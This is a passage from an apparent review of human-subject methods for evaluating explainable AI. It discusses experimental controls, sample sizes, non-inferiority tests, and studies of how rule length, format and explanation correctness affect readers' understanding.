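A score is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 102 people to judge from photographs whether the fat content of a meal was above a given percentage. People who worked alone were right 46% of the time. Those who saw recommendations from a simulated AI were right 68% of the time, and those who also saw explanations were right 74% of the time. Without the group that saw only recommendations, the explanations would seem to have added 28 points instead of 6. Following every recommendation would have scored about 75%, so even the group with explanations did no better than the AI alone.

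The groups must also contain similar people. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people, each of whom saw only one version. Pilot studies with 54 people had produced some careless answers, so Silva and colleagues added a five-question quiz on the instructions and assigned people to groups only if they made no mistakes. Removing people after assignment is risky because a confusing explanation could look better than it is if its weakest readers were removed.

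In forward simulation, the explanation mustn't give away the answer. If "approve" is deleted from "approve, because income is high", people can still infer the answer, since only one of the bank's rules mentions high income and it always leads to approval. The safest method is to explain the decisions on one set of applicants, take the explanations away and ask people to predict the decisions on new applicants.

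The test cases should be balanced too. If the model approves 85% of applicants and the test contains the same proportion, a participant who always answers "approve" scores 85%, compared with 50% on a test with equal numbers of approvals and refusals. The researcher should tell participants about the even split, or they may assume that most applicants succeed. Many of the cases should also lie near the boundary. Nearly everyone will predict approval for someone with a large income and no debt, so such a case doesn't show where they think "high" begins.

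People can also answer from general knowledge. Most would expect a bank to refuse applicants with large debts, regardless of the explanation. One remedy is to use invented material, such as the alien creature in the game by Suffian's group. But this removes part of the benefit of a granular explanation, whose words are supposed to draw on what the reader already knows. For fuzzy rules, it is better to keep the familiar words and include cases where the model departs from common sense. The bank's model, for example, treats incomes of $40,000 and $400,000 alike and refuses applicants with either income if their debt reaches 60%.

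### Checking that people read the explanation

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found that people often barely look at explanations. They analysed data from 283 participants who predicted which university students would drop out. Each participant made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

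For some participants, the researchers also hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling them to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% didn't follow the instruction. This probably overstates how often people overlook explanations, because the instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first choice, and people generally spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them.

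Participants didn't do better when they took longer. Their final choices were right 75.1% of the time when they took less than two seconds and 66.8% when they took more than 20. The bank therefore can't infer from a good score that participants read its explanations. Reading them may still help, because people may take longer over harder cases.

A useful check would ask participants about the content of several explanations after those explanations have left the screen, and would include some surprising decisions. But too many checks would make participants read more carefully than customers do.

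Asking people to choose before they see the AI's answer, as Spillner and colleagues did, shows whether they can tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Among participants with no experience of AI who read explanations in full sentences, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%, so the explanations persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong. However, participants who had spent longer on their first choice were less willing to change it, so asking for one may make people more stubborn.

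### How many people to recruit

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on how much individual scores vary, which the standard deviation σ measures:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × σ² / δ².

The value 1.645 comes from a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm, and 0.842 comes from a power of 80%, which is the chance that the experiment will detect a true difference of δ. A one-sided test checks only whether the explanation raises scores, and the researcher must choose it before seeing the data.

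With a standard deviation of 0.17 and 50 people in each group, the experiment can detect a difference of about 8.5 percentage points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 143 people in each group, or 182 with a two-sided test. The value of 0.17 is realistic for forward simulation, as standard deviations ranged from 0.125 to 0.237 in the 200-person experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. The required group size varies widely across that range.

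| Standard deviation | People per group for 5 points | People per group for 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 78 | 20 |
| 0.17 | 143 | 36 |
| 0.237 | 278 | 70 |

Asking more questions can reduce the standard deviation, because part of it comes from luck. If people answer 16 questions and are right 60% of the time, luck produces a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/16) = 0.12. Raising the number of questions to 40 would cut the total standard deviation from 0.17 to about 0.14, and 99 people per group would then be enough to detect a difference of 5 points. In the study of fuzzy trees by Fernández and colleagues, the 13 people in each group judged only four beers each. If each answer had an even chance of being right, luck would produce a standard deviation of 0.25, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 24 points or more.

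Another way to use fewer participants is to give everyone both explanations, in random order. If people's two scores have a correlation of 0.5, 72 people are enough to detect a difference of 5 points, compared with 286 split between two groups. However, someone who has learned the model from the first explanation still knows it when she reads the second, so the bank would need a different model for each explanation, and the two models would have to be equally hard to learn.

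### Showing that a shorter explanation is no worse

The bank may only need an explanation that is shorter and works about as well. An ordinary test can't establish this, since it may find no significant difference simply because it had too few participants. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the short explanation is worse by at least some margin, and the data have to rule this out.

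The researcher sets the margin in advance, as the largest loss she would accept, say 5 points. She then takes the average score with the short explanation minus the average with the full one, and calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. The short explanation passes if the whole interval lies above −5 points. Here are three possible results with a standard deviation of 0.17.

| People per group | Observed difference | Lower end of interval | Result |
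|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | −5.6 | not shown |
| 143 | −1 | −4.3 | non-inferior |
| 143 | −2 | −5.3 | not shown |

In the first row, the two groups have the same average, but with 50 people in each, the experiment still can't rule out a loss of 5 points. To reach 80% power, the test needs 143 people per group if the explanations are in fact equally good, and about 400 per group if the short one is in fact 2 points worse.

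A bad experiment can make this test easy to pass. If nobody understands either explanation, both groups score at chance and the short explanation appears to be no worse. The bank therefore needs a third group that gets no explanation, and the group with the full explanation should clearly outscore it. The margin must also be small compared with the difference between those two groups. In the experiment on meals, explanations added 6 points to the score, so with a margin of 5 points, an explanation that lost most of this benefit could still have passed.

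### Predicting a model and making decisions with it

Besides the experiment on judging fat content, Buçinca and colleagues ran one in which 183 people predicted what the AI would say about the same meals. They call this a proxy task because researchers use such predictions as a stand-in for real decisions. Both experiments compared explanations that showed four photographs of similar meals with explanations that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

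| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task didn't show that the photographs would help people resist the AI's mistakes, and people's preferences in it were the reverse of those in the decision task. The preferences in the decision task were also misleading, because people preferred the list of ingredients and trusted it more, although they caught fewer mistakes with it. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

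They think the difference is due to effort, because people who have to predict the AI must study its explanations, whereas people deciding about a meal can skip them. A small interview study gave some support to this. Eleven people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, like the people in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them think harder. Interviews like these can help a bank improve its wording, but may mislead it about how customers read.

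In this experiment, which is often cited against forward simulation, participants could do well on the prediction task without using the explanations. They saw the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always predicted the true answer would have scored 75%, well above the actual average of 64%. A better prediction task might have found a difference between the explanations. The experiment also dates from 2020, covered one subject area and used a simulated AI, so it can't show how often prediction and decision tasks give different results. It does show that they can, which is reason enough for the bank to follow a successful prediction test with one in which loan officers make decisions.

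### Conclusions that an explanation doesn't support

A reader can understand everything in an explanation and still draw false conclusions about what it leaves out. If a bank writes "we refused your application because your debt is high", an applicant may conclude that debt matters more to the model than income, which doesn't follow from the sentence.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for such mistakes with 200 participants. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that predict the risk of a disease. After each one, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement true or false, but not the other.

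For statements that the explanation settled, participants were right 85% of the time with a plot of how two features change the prediction, 68% with a chart of each feature's overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual sentence, and 50% with the model itself, shown as a formula or a tree. They did much worse on statements that the explanation left open. The best result was 39%, with counterfactual sentences, while guessing among the three answers would give 33%. Many people who saw the plot, for instance, wrongly accepted or rejected the claim that its two features were the most influential of the seven. Those who made such mistakes were more confident than those who answered correctly.

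Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but the evidence is mixed. On the open statements, participants did worse with the plot and the chart than with counterfactual sentences, but not significantly worse than with the model itself, which they had understood least. Participants who did well on the settled statements did about as well on the open ones as everyone else. The safer conclusion is that people read too much into explanations of every kind.

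The bank can borrow this format by adding statements such as "debt matters more to the model than income" to its test and asking how confident people are in each answer. It should vary the number of open statements on each screen, because the original study always had exactly one, which an observant participant could have exploited. The bank should also design its attention checks more carefully. Only one person in the original study failed them, but the answers were on the same page as the questions, so people could pass without having read the explanation beforehand.

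Listing everything an explanation leaves out would overwhelm readers. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, instead suggest adding a second explanation that fills the most misleading gap. For example, a counterfactual sentence describes what would change one decision but not how much each feature contributed to it, so they would pair it with a list of contributions rather than with decision rules, which they consider largely redundant. They have not yet tested any of these pairs on readers.

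### How much could an explanation help?

An explanation can fail because it is bad or because people had little room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to separate these possibilities. The researcher first specifies the decision, the facts that make it right or wrong, and a score for each outcome, then estimates three quantities.

Suppose 70% of the bank's applicants would repay, and a loan officer scores 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake. Approving everyone scores 0.70 on average. An ideal decision-maker, who knows exactly how the details in an application relate to repayment, might score 0.85. Suppose also that unaided loan officers score 0.78 and officers with explanations score 0.80.

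| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value: the most that anyone could gain from the applications | 0.85 − 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Human-complementary value: what unaided officers still miss | 0.85 − 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Behavioural value: what officers gain from the explanations | 0.80 − 0.78 | 0.02 |

The explanations produced less than a third of the possible improvement. If unaided officers had already scored 0.84, even a perfect explanation could have added only 0.01, and the bank would have needed a very large experiment to detect it.

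The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation. A program computes the explanation from the application and the model's output, so the explanation can't add any information about the applicant. Guo and colleagues prove this. An explanation can help real people only because they don't make full use of the application and the output.

The same calculation shows why balanced test cases matter in forward simulation, where participants predict the model's output. Someone who knew the model perfectly would score 1. If 85% of the outputs are "approve", a participant who always gives that answer scores 0.85, so understanding the model can raise the score by at most 0.15. With balanced cases, the same strategy scores 0.50, and understanding can add up to 0.50.

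Guo and colleagues applied the framework to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Adding explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points, depending on the kind of explanation and the product. In the reanalysis, most of these explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already reflected. The researchers could have learned this from a pilot study without explanations before recruiting the remaining participants. Such results may be common. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, in which explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

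In the other experiment, people tried to detect fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help, so they had much more room to improve. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11). But highlighting words at random also raised it by 7 (3 to 10), so most of the benefit of highlighting may not have depended on which words were highlighted. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully, or follow the AI more often.

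A framework that only scores decisions can't distinguish these possibilities from understanding. The bank would also need to ask participants to predict the model's output (forward simulation), and to add a group who see explanations that mention income or debt at random.

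## How rule length, named concepts and detail affect readers

Anyone building a granular model must decide how coarse to make it, for example whether to write three broad rules or ten narrow ones, and whether to name a recurring combination of conditions or spell it out each time. Structural indices give better scores to smaller models because designers assume that people find them easier to read. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption on readers, but with crisp rules, formulas and charts instead of fuzzy sets.

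### Lines, terms and concepts

The most direct evidence concerns decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues ran the first experiments in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018). Much of the same team repeated them with more tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

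Participants read rules that an AI had supposedly learned about individual aliens, such as which meals or medicines suit them. Nobody knows anything about aliens, so people had to use the rules. The researchers wrote the rules by hand and left them on the screen while people answered. They varied:

- the number of lines, from 2 to 10
- the number of terms (types of food or drug) in each recommendation, either 2 or 5
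- how often each condition appeared in the list, up to five times
- the number of intermediate concepts, from 1 to 5, and whether these had names

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that other rules refer to, such as "coughing or checking the news".

In 2018, participants only had to verify whether a recommendation fitted the rules. The 2019 experiments also asked them to choose a recommendation themselves (simulation) and to judge whether changing one observation would make a recommendation right or wrong (counterfactual simulation). The team analysed only 452 of the 600 people recruited for the first round and 367 of the 900 recruited for the second, mainly because many failed the practice questions. The results therefore apply to people who could already follow such rules.

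The table shows the estimated extra time per correct answer, in seconds.

| Change | 2018: meals | 2018: medicines | 2019: meals | 2019: medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term per recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more appearance of each condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| One more intermediate concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |

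Only the last two effects were significant in all four columns after correction for multiple tests. Adding one concept slowed readers about as much as adding five or six lines in 2019, and one or two lines in 2018.

Accuracy changed much less. In 2019, no feature of the rules had a significant effect on it. In 2018, longer lists led to slightly more mistakes about medicines, while extra concepts led to slightly fewer. Narayanan's group suggest that some kinds of complexity make people concentrate. Participants were also told to put accuracy before speed, so they could take longer over harder rules. In pilot studies with a time limit, people made many more mistakes. A loan officer in a hurry might therefore make more mistakes than these participants did.

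In the 2019 experiments, participants also rated the explanations that took longer to use as more difficult. On a five-point scale, they rated ten-line explanations about 0.4 points harder than two-line ones, and explanations with five concepts 0.7 to 1.0 points harder than those with one. Lage and colleagues warn that workers on a paid platform earn more per hour when they finish sooner, which may be why they preferred explanations they could use quickly.

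### Does it help to name a concept?

People answered 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules did not use named concepts, although both teams had expected names to save time. With a named concept, the rules might be "if the alien is coughing or checking the news, it is windy" and "if it is windy and a weekend, recommend fruit and grains". Without the name, they become one rule, "if the alien is coughing or checking the news, and it is a weekend, recommend fruit and grains". People also tended to rate the unnamed versions as easier, but this difference was significant in only one of the four comparisons. Naming had no significant effect on accuracy, and the estimated effects had opposite signs in the two years.

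Readers took longer with named concepts partly because each name adds a line, for an average of three extra lines. Three lines would take 10 to 11 seconds at the 2018 rates, which is most of the delay, but only 3 to 4 seconds of the 8 to 13 second delay at the 2019 rates. The rest may come from having to find a definition in one place and apply it in another.

A labelled granule resembles a named concept, so these results count against the idea that labels automatically make rules easier. But the names were unlikely to help in these experiments. "Windy" is an arbitrary label for coughing or checking the news, so knowing the word's usual meaning doesn't help. Every question also concerned a new alien with new rules, so people had no time to learn a vocabulary. A nurse who reads "fever" in twenty rules a day already knows roughly what it covers. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by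 Ute Schmid and others in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes sped up simulation.

Familiar words have a different risk. The participants had to look up "windy" on the screen, but a reader who thinks she knows what "high" means may answer quickly and wrongly, so the label would reduce her accuracy rather than increase her response time. An experiment could test this by giving readers the same rules with a familiar word, with the word and its range, and with the range alone.

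### Miller's seven items

Designers often defend small models by citing the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold seven plus or minus two items in working memory. The usual maximum of nine terms per feature matches the top of that range.

This limit concerns what people hold in their heads, but readers of a printed list can look for the lines that apply and ignore the others. In the 2019 experiments, lists of ten lines did not significantly reduce accuracy, which is hard to explain if people can't cope with more than seven rules. The experiments tested only three lengths in each round, so they couldn't have located a precise threshold.

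Counting rules also doesn't show how many of Miller's items a particular reader has to remember, because an item isn't the same as a rule or a word. Both decision-set papers give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. The nine letters become three items, but only for someone who knows the agencies. Similarly, "fever and cough" could be one item for a doctor and two for a patient, while "windy" was a new item for everybody.

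The limit matters more when people have to use a model from memory, like the engineer who put away her printouts before predicting the tree's forecast. The decision-set experiments didn't test people this way.

### Predicting a small model and catching its mistakes

There is some evidence that people can memorise a very small model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people and preregistered hypotheses. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula, which used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the formula's weights (the clear versions) and others saw only its predictions (the black-box versions). For almost all the apartments, every version gave the same rounded prediction, so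 the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

In a pilot study, people who had seen the small, clear formula made first guesses about new apartments before seeing it again. Their guesses were closer to the formula's predictions than other people's were. The researchers suspect that these participants had absorbed the formula's weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

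In the first two experiments, participants predicted the formula's output and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those with the small clear formula predicted its output best. Those with the clear eight-feature formula did worse than everyone else, including people who saw no weights. Showing people how a model works may therefore not help them predict its output if there is too much to take in.

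Better prediction did not lead to better decisions. People with the small, clear formula followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed the black box's. On ordinary apartments, everybody would have done better on average by copying the formula.

To test whether people could catch the model's mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for such a small home. People who could see the weights corrected this overestimate less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used lower prices, but not in the third, in which people estimated every price before they learned there was a model.

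Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the weights distract people from the odd apartment. The other is that people who correctly predict the model's inflated price may then stay close to it in their own estimates. The fourth experiment dropped the prediction task and used only the two-feature formula. People who saw its weights still corrected the model's mistakes less, so the effect doesn't depend on that task.

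Some participants in the fourth experiment also saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the formula, and the clear and black-box groups no longer differed significantly. This fits the idea that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment. But the warning also pointed directly to the formula's weakness, so it could have worked for that reason alone.

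A bank could adopt the warning without changing its model, since a program can flag unusual applicants. It should also test error spotting separately from forward simulation, because the version that was best for forward simulation in these experiments was worse than a black box for error spotting. However, the experiments used a single linear formula and lay participants, and a fuzzy rule might distract readers less than a set of weights.

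### Complete and simplified explanations

A builder can also keep a large model and show people only part of how it works. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right* with a music recommender that found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. They varied how complete and how correct the explanations were, and they call correctness "soundness".

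| Group | What people saw about the choice of song | How much of the system the explanation covered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | sample of the real trees | most |
| Medium on both | one tree that imitates them | medium |
| Correct but incomplete | sample of the real trees | least |
| Complete but simplified | one rule about one feature | most |

Seventeen people listened to up to eight recommended songs, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. Their scores depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the system.

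People with complete and correct explanations had three of the four highest scores, while most people with medium explanations were near the bottom. Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium explanations to work best. People in the two groups with the most complete explanations named an average of 5.5 features that the system really used and 4.6 that it didn't. People in the other groups named an average of 4.3 that it used and 6.3 that it didn't. The group with one-feature rules gave the three lowest ratings of trust. One person in that group couldn't understand why the explanation repeatedly mentioned loudness but never energy.

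Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive. The scoring may also favour complete explanations, because they give people more correct facts to repeat. The sessions were long and a researcher asked questions throughout, so people probably read more carefully than they would at home.

Later studies also find that people like detail. In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) compared summaries with detailed descriptions of the data used to train an AI. Their 32 participants preferred the detailed versions, which took more mental effort but raised their perceived understanding, trust and sense of fairness. Hiding the details until people asked for them did not effectively reduce the effort, but it made people feel they had learned more. This evidence concerns perceived understanding, and the explanations described data rather than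 rules for reaching a decision.

Whether readers want more detail depends on the type of detail. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied a system that reasons in logical steps about events such as illegal fishing. They shortened its explanations by removing one type of information at a time and showed them to 123 members of the public and five experts. People generally preferred the longer explanations, but only after the program had removed the low-level logic, such as the step from "she is on the yacht" and "the yacht is at this position" to "she is at this position". They gave lower ratings to explanations that included common sense or unnecessary background, and the experts didn't need the background. Blom and colleagues conclude that designers should ask which types of information a reader needs, rather than whether people like short or long explanations.

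Blom's group cite experiments by Bechlivanidis and others in which people preferred detailed explanations even when they considered the details irrelevant to the event. A designer who adds conditions until readers are satisfied may therefore add conditions that don't help them predict anything.

### Text or chart, one decision or the whole model

Two explanations can contain the same details and still seem very different to readers. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied explanations for QCancer, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. One method, Occlusion-1, resets one feature at a time to a healthy value and records how the risk changes. The other, SHAP, averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Participants saw SHAP results as a chart and Occlusion-1 results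 as either a chart or a list of sentences.

The numbers are easy to misread as shares of a patient's risk. One invented patient has a risk of 31.9%. In the Occlusion-1 explanation, difficulty swallowing raised it by 30.8%, which means her risk would be 1.1% without the symptom. Her age, indigestion, smoking and loss of appetite also have large percentages, and the five add up to 110.6%, so they cannot be shares of her risk.

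On average, 94 members of the public rated their understanding at 6.55 out of 10 for the sentences, 5.49 for the chart with the same content and 5.62 for the SHAP chart. The averages for 69 medical students were 6.73, 6.81 and 6.18, so the students, unlike the public, didn't rate the sentences above the matching chart.

Rago and colleagues also asked people to pick the correct meaning of the percentages from four descriptions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The published odds convert to success rates of roughly 32% for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 among the public, and 24% and 39% among the students. Only the students' score for Occlusion-1 was reliably above chance, and the difference between the methods was not significant in either group. Yet 72% of the public and 86% of the students correctly named the most important feature in at least three of four explanations, so many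 participants could find the largest number without knowing what it measured. The researchers accept that the question may have been too hard. But they consider the four descriptions simple, and think the low scores cast doubt on how well people understand this kind of explanation in general. The results give no reason to think that the sentences' higher ratings reflected better understanding.

A designer must also choose whether to explain one decision or the whole model. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two of their own experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 judged job candidates with advice from an AI. "Local" explanations showed how much each feature contributed to one decision. "Model-centric" explanations were meant to describe the model's general logic, but the loan version used Anchor, a program that finds an if-then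 rule for a single prediction. The loan experiment was therefore closer to a comparison of feature weights with rules than of explanations of one decision with explanations of the whole model.

When the AI was right, local explanations multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.46 (p = 0.03). By the published estimates, accuracy rose from about 73% to 81% when the AI was confident and from 49% to 59% when it wasn't. This doesn't show that people understood more, because an explanation that merely persuaded them to follow a correct AI would have the same effect.

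Cases where the AI is wrong can help separate understanding from persuasion, but Cau and Spano report only the 133 decisions where it was both wrong and unsure. People who said they didn't much enjoy effortful thinking copied the AI's mistakes less with local explanations than with model-centric ones, while people who said they did enjoy it copied them more with local explanations. This interaction was barely significant (p = 0.041). The sizes of these effects are also unclear, because the text gives copying rates between 11% and 28% while the regression table implies 62% to 81% for job candidates. This evidence isn't yet strong enough for designers to assign explanations by personality.

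### When fewer rules are easier

The studies seem to disagree about whether shorter explanations are better because they shortened different things. In the decision-set experiments, every list described its alien completely, whether it had two rules for a simple alien or ten for a complicated one, so readers of the short list missed nothing. In the music study, the short explanations left out parts of the same complicated system, and people filled the gaps with wrong guesses. It is reasonable to prefer fewer rules for ease of understanding when choosing between models that predict about equally well, as the two apartment formulas did, but that is a poor reason to hide most of a large model's rules.

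What helps readers also depends on the task. Someone checking one recommendation against rules on a screen benefits from having less to search. Someone describing a whole system needs to know all its parts, and someone looking for a mistake has to notice what is odd about the case, which a rule of any length may not mention. Preferences also depend on the setting. Paid workers answering a dozen or more timed questions rated longer rules as harder, while the 32 participants who assessed an AI's training data wanted more information. In the beer survey by Stepin's group, more complex explanations seemed more informative but less readable, so even one person's preference can depend on the question asked.

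The decision-set results suggest that builders should worry more about how many definitions a reader must look up than about one or two extra lines. They also suggest that repeating a condition in several rules does readers little harm, although Lage and colleagues note that researchers have worked hard to avoid such overlap. This advice may not apply to fuzzy rules, because several of them can apply to the same case and give conflicting answers, whereas the alien's rules gave one definite answer once the reader found the right line.

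## Whether more accurate explanations produce more understanding

The rules in the alien experiments were always correct, whatever their length, but explanations of real models are often incorrect, and readers usually can't tell. Developers therefore score explanations for correctness and try to raise the score. They assume that readers will understand a model better if the explanation matches it more closely. Few researchers have tested this assumption, because it is hard to vary an explanation's correctness without changing anything else about it.

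### Sliding the highlighted region

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Gregor Baer and three colleagues tested whether more accurate explanations produce more understanding. They showed 200 participants wavy lines, each made of 200 points, that a simulated AI had sorted into class A or class B. Each line was a random walk except for a stretch of 30 points, which contained an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. The random parts had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants couldn't pick out the important stretch by eye.

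The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured band over the part of the line that the AI had supposedly used. In the fully correct version, the band covered the correct stretch, with a little noise to make it look realistic. In the other versions, the researchers slid the band left or right until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the correct stretch. Apart from their position, the bands looked the same. Even a fully correct band showed only where to look, not whether a peak meant A or B.

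Each participant saw only one level of correctness. In 20 training trials, they predicted the AI's classification and then saw its answer. In 20 test trials, they made predictions with the heatmap but didn't see the AI's answer. This is a forward simulation test, and since half the lines belonged to each class, guessing would score 0.5 on average. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

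| Overlap | People | Mean score | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

The researchers planned five comparisons before collecting data. For each, they tested whether the less correct heatmaps lowered the score and used a non-inferiority test to see whether they could rule out a loss of 10 percentage points (two extra mistakes in 20 trials).

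| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to 1.7 | inconclusive |
| 70% and 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | lower, and a loss of 10 points is possible |
| 55% and 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | lower, and a loss of 10 points is possible |
| 70% and 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | lower, and a loss of 10 points is possible |
| 55% and 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to 3.2 | no meaningful difference |

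Correctness therefore did matter. The three reductions remain significant even after a strict correction for five comparisons, which the researchers didn't apply. Baer's group also see signs of a threshold between 100% and 70%, below which it makes little difference how wrong the heatmap is.

The evidence for a threshold is weaker. With 70% overlap, people scored only 4.4 points above chance, so the comparison between 70% and 55% could hardly have shown a further 10-point loss, which would have meant doing worse than guessing. A straight line that drops 5.4 points for every 15 points of lost overlap also passes within about 2 points of each of the four averages, and random variation could easily account for the gaps. The scores might therefore be falling steadily until they reach chance.

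Because the experiment had no group without heatmaps, it can't show whether the worst heatmaps were useless or drew people's attention away from the right part of the line. Each participant's heatmaps were also as flawed in training as in the test, so someone who scored badly may never have discovered the rule, or may have known it and looked in the wrong place.

### Why a correct explanation was not enough

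In the fully correct group, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 test lines correctly. Someone guessing would have less than a 1% chance of doing that, so these participants had learned something. Many of the others stayed near chance. In the groups with 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who did very well, rather than lowering everyone's score slightly.

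Those who learned seem to have done so quickly. In the fully correct group, average accuracy in training was reliably above chance by the seventh trial and stayed there. Average accuracy in the other three groups was never reliably above chance during training.

Only 14 people in the fully correct group named the right pattern, and 12 of them were among the 23 high scorers. Of the other 11 high scorers, nine described a wrong pattern, such as a trend, and two described none. These 11 may have learned to recognise a shape without being able to describe it, since a squiggly line is hard to put into words. In the group with 85% overlap, 17 people named the pattern, but nine of them got fewer than 16 lines right. A short answer such as "peaks" counted as correct, and a person could write that without knowing which peaks mattered.

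Baer's group can't explain why so many people failed with a perfect heatmap. The format may have confused some of them. When the researchers asked what the AI looked for, 23 people across all four groups described only the coloured areas and didn't mention the line underneath. One wrote something like "hot areas", which is true of every trial and so doesn't help predict anything. Others may not have tried very hard, since the median participant finished the study in about 12 minutes.

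### What comparisons of existing methods found

Earlier studies took existing explanation methods, computed how faithful each one was, and checked whether people did better with the more faithful ones. The largest, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), recruited 1,150 people and tested six methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier relied on. One classifier told huskies from wolves mostly by whether the background was snow or grass. Another sorted leaves into two plant families, and a third often confused two species of fox.

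Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and the highlights, then predicted its answers for seven new images without highlights. They did this three times. To score each method, Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of its users by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the highlights helped. Another group saw highlights that had nothing to do with the classifier.

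| Task | Scores of the six methods | Unrelated highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Foxes | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

To measure faithfulness, they removed the highlighted pixels in order of importance and recorded how fast the classifier's confidence fell. This score poorly predicted how much a method helped people. On the two tasks where explanations were useful, some of the most faithful methods helped least. No method consistently helped people most. Saliency, the simplest method, tied for worst for huskies and wolves but was among the best for leaves.

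The similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes was a better predictor of understanding. When the highlights fall on the ears of both foxes, a viewer can tell that the classifier uses the ears but not which property of the ears matters. Similarly, the heatmaps on the wavy lines left readers to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. A rule such as "if the ears are long, then kit fox" states the property directly, which is an advantage of granular explanations, provided the rule is right and readers agree on what "long" means.

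Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three highlighting methods with 166 technology graduates. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants saw three highlighted images, estimated how often the classifier was right about that kind of object, and predicted which of six further images it would get right. The three ways of judging a method gave three different answers:

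- By seven computed scores, Guided Backpropagation was best, with the top result on four of them.
- By people's performance, Grad-CAM was best. Estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18.1 points on average, compared with 20.3 for Guided Backpropagation and 21.3 for LIME.
- By ratings of trust and satisfaction, there was no significant difference.

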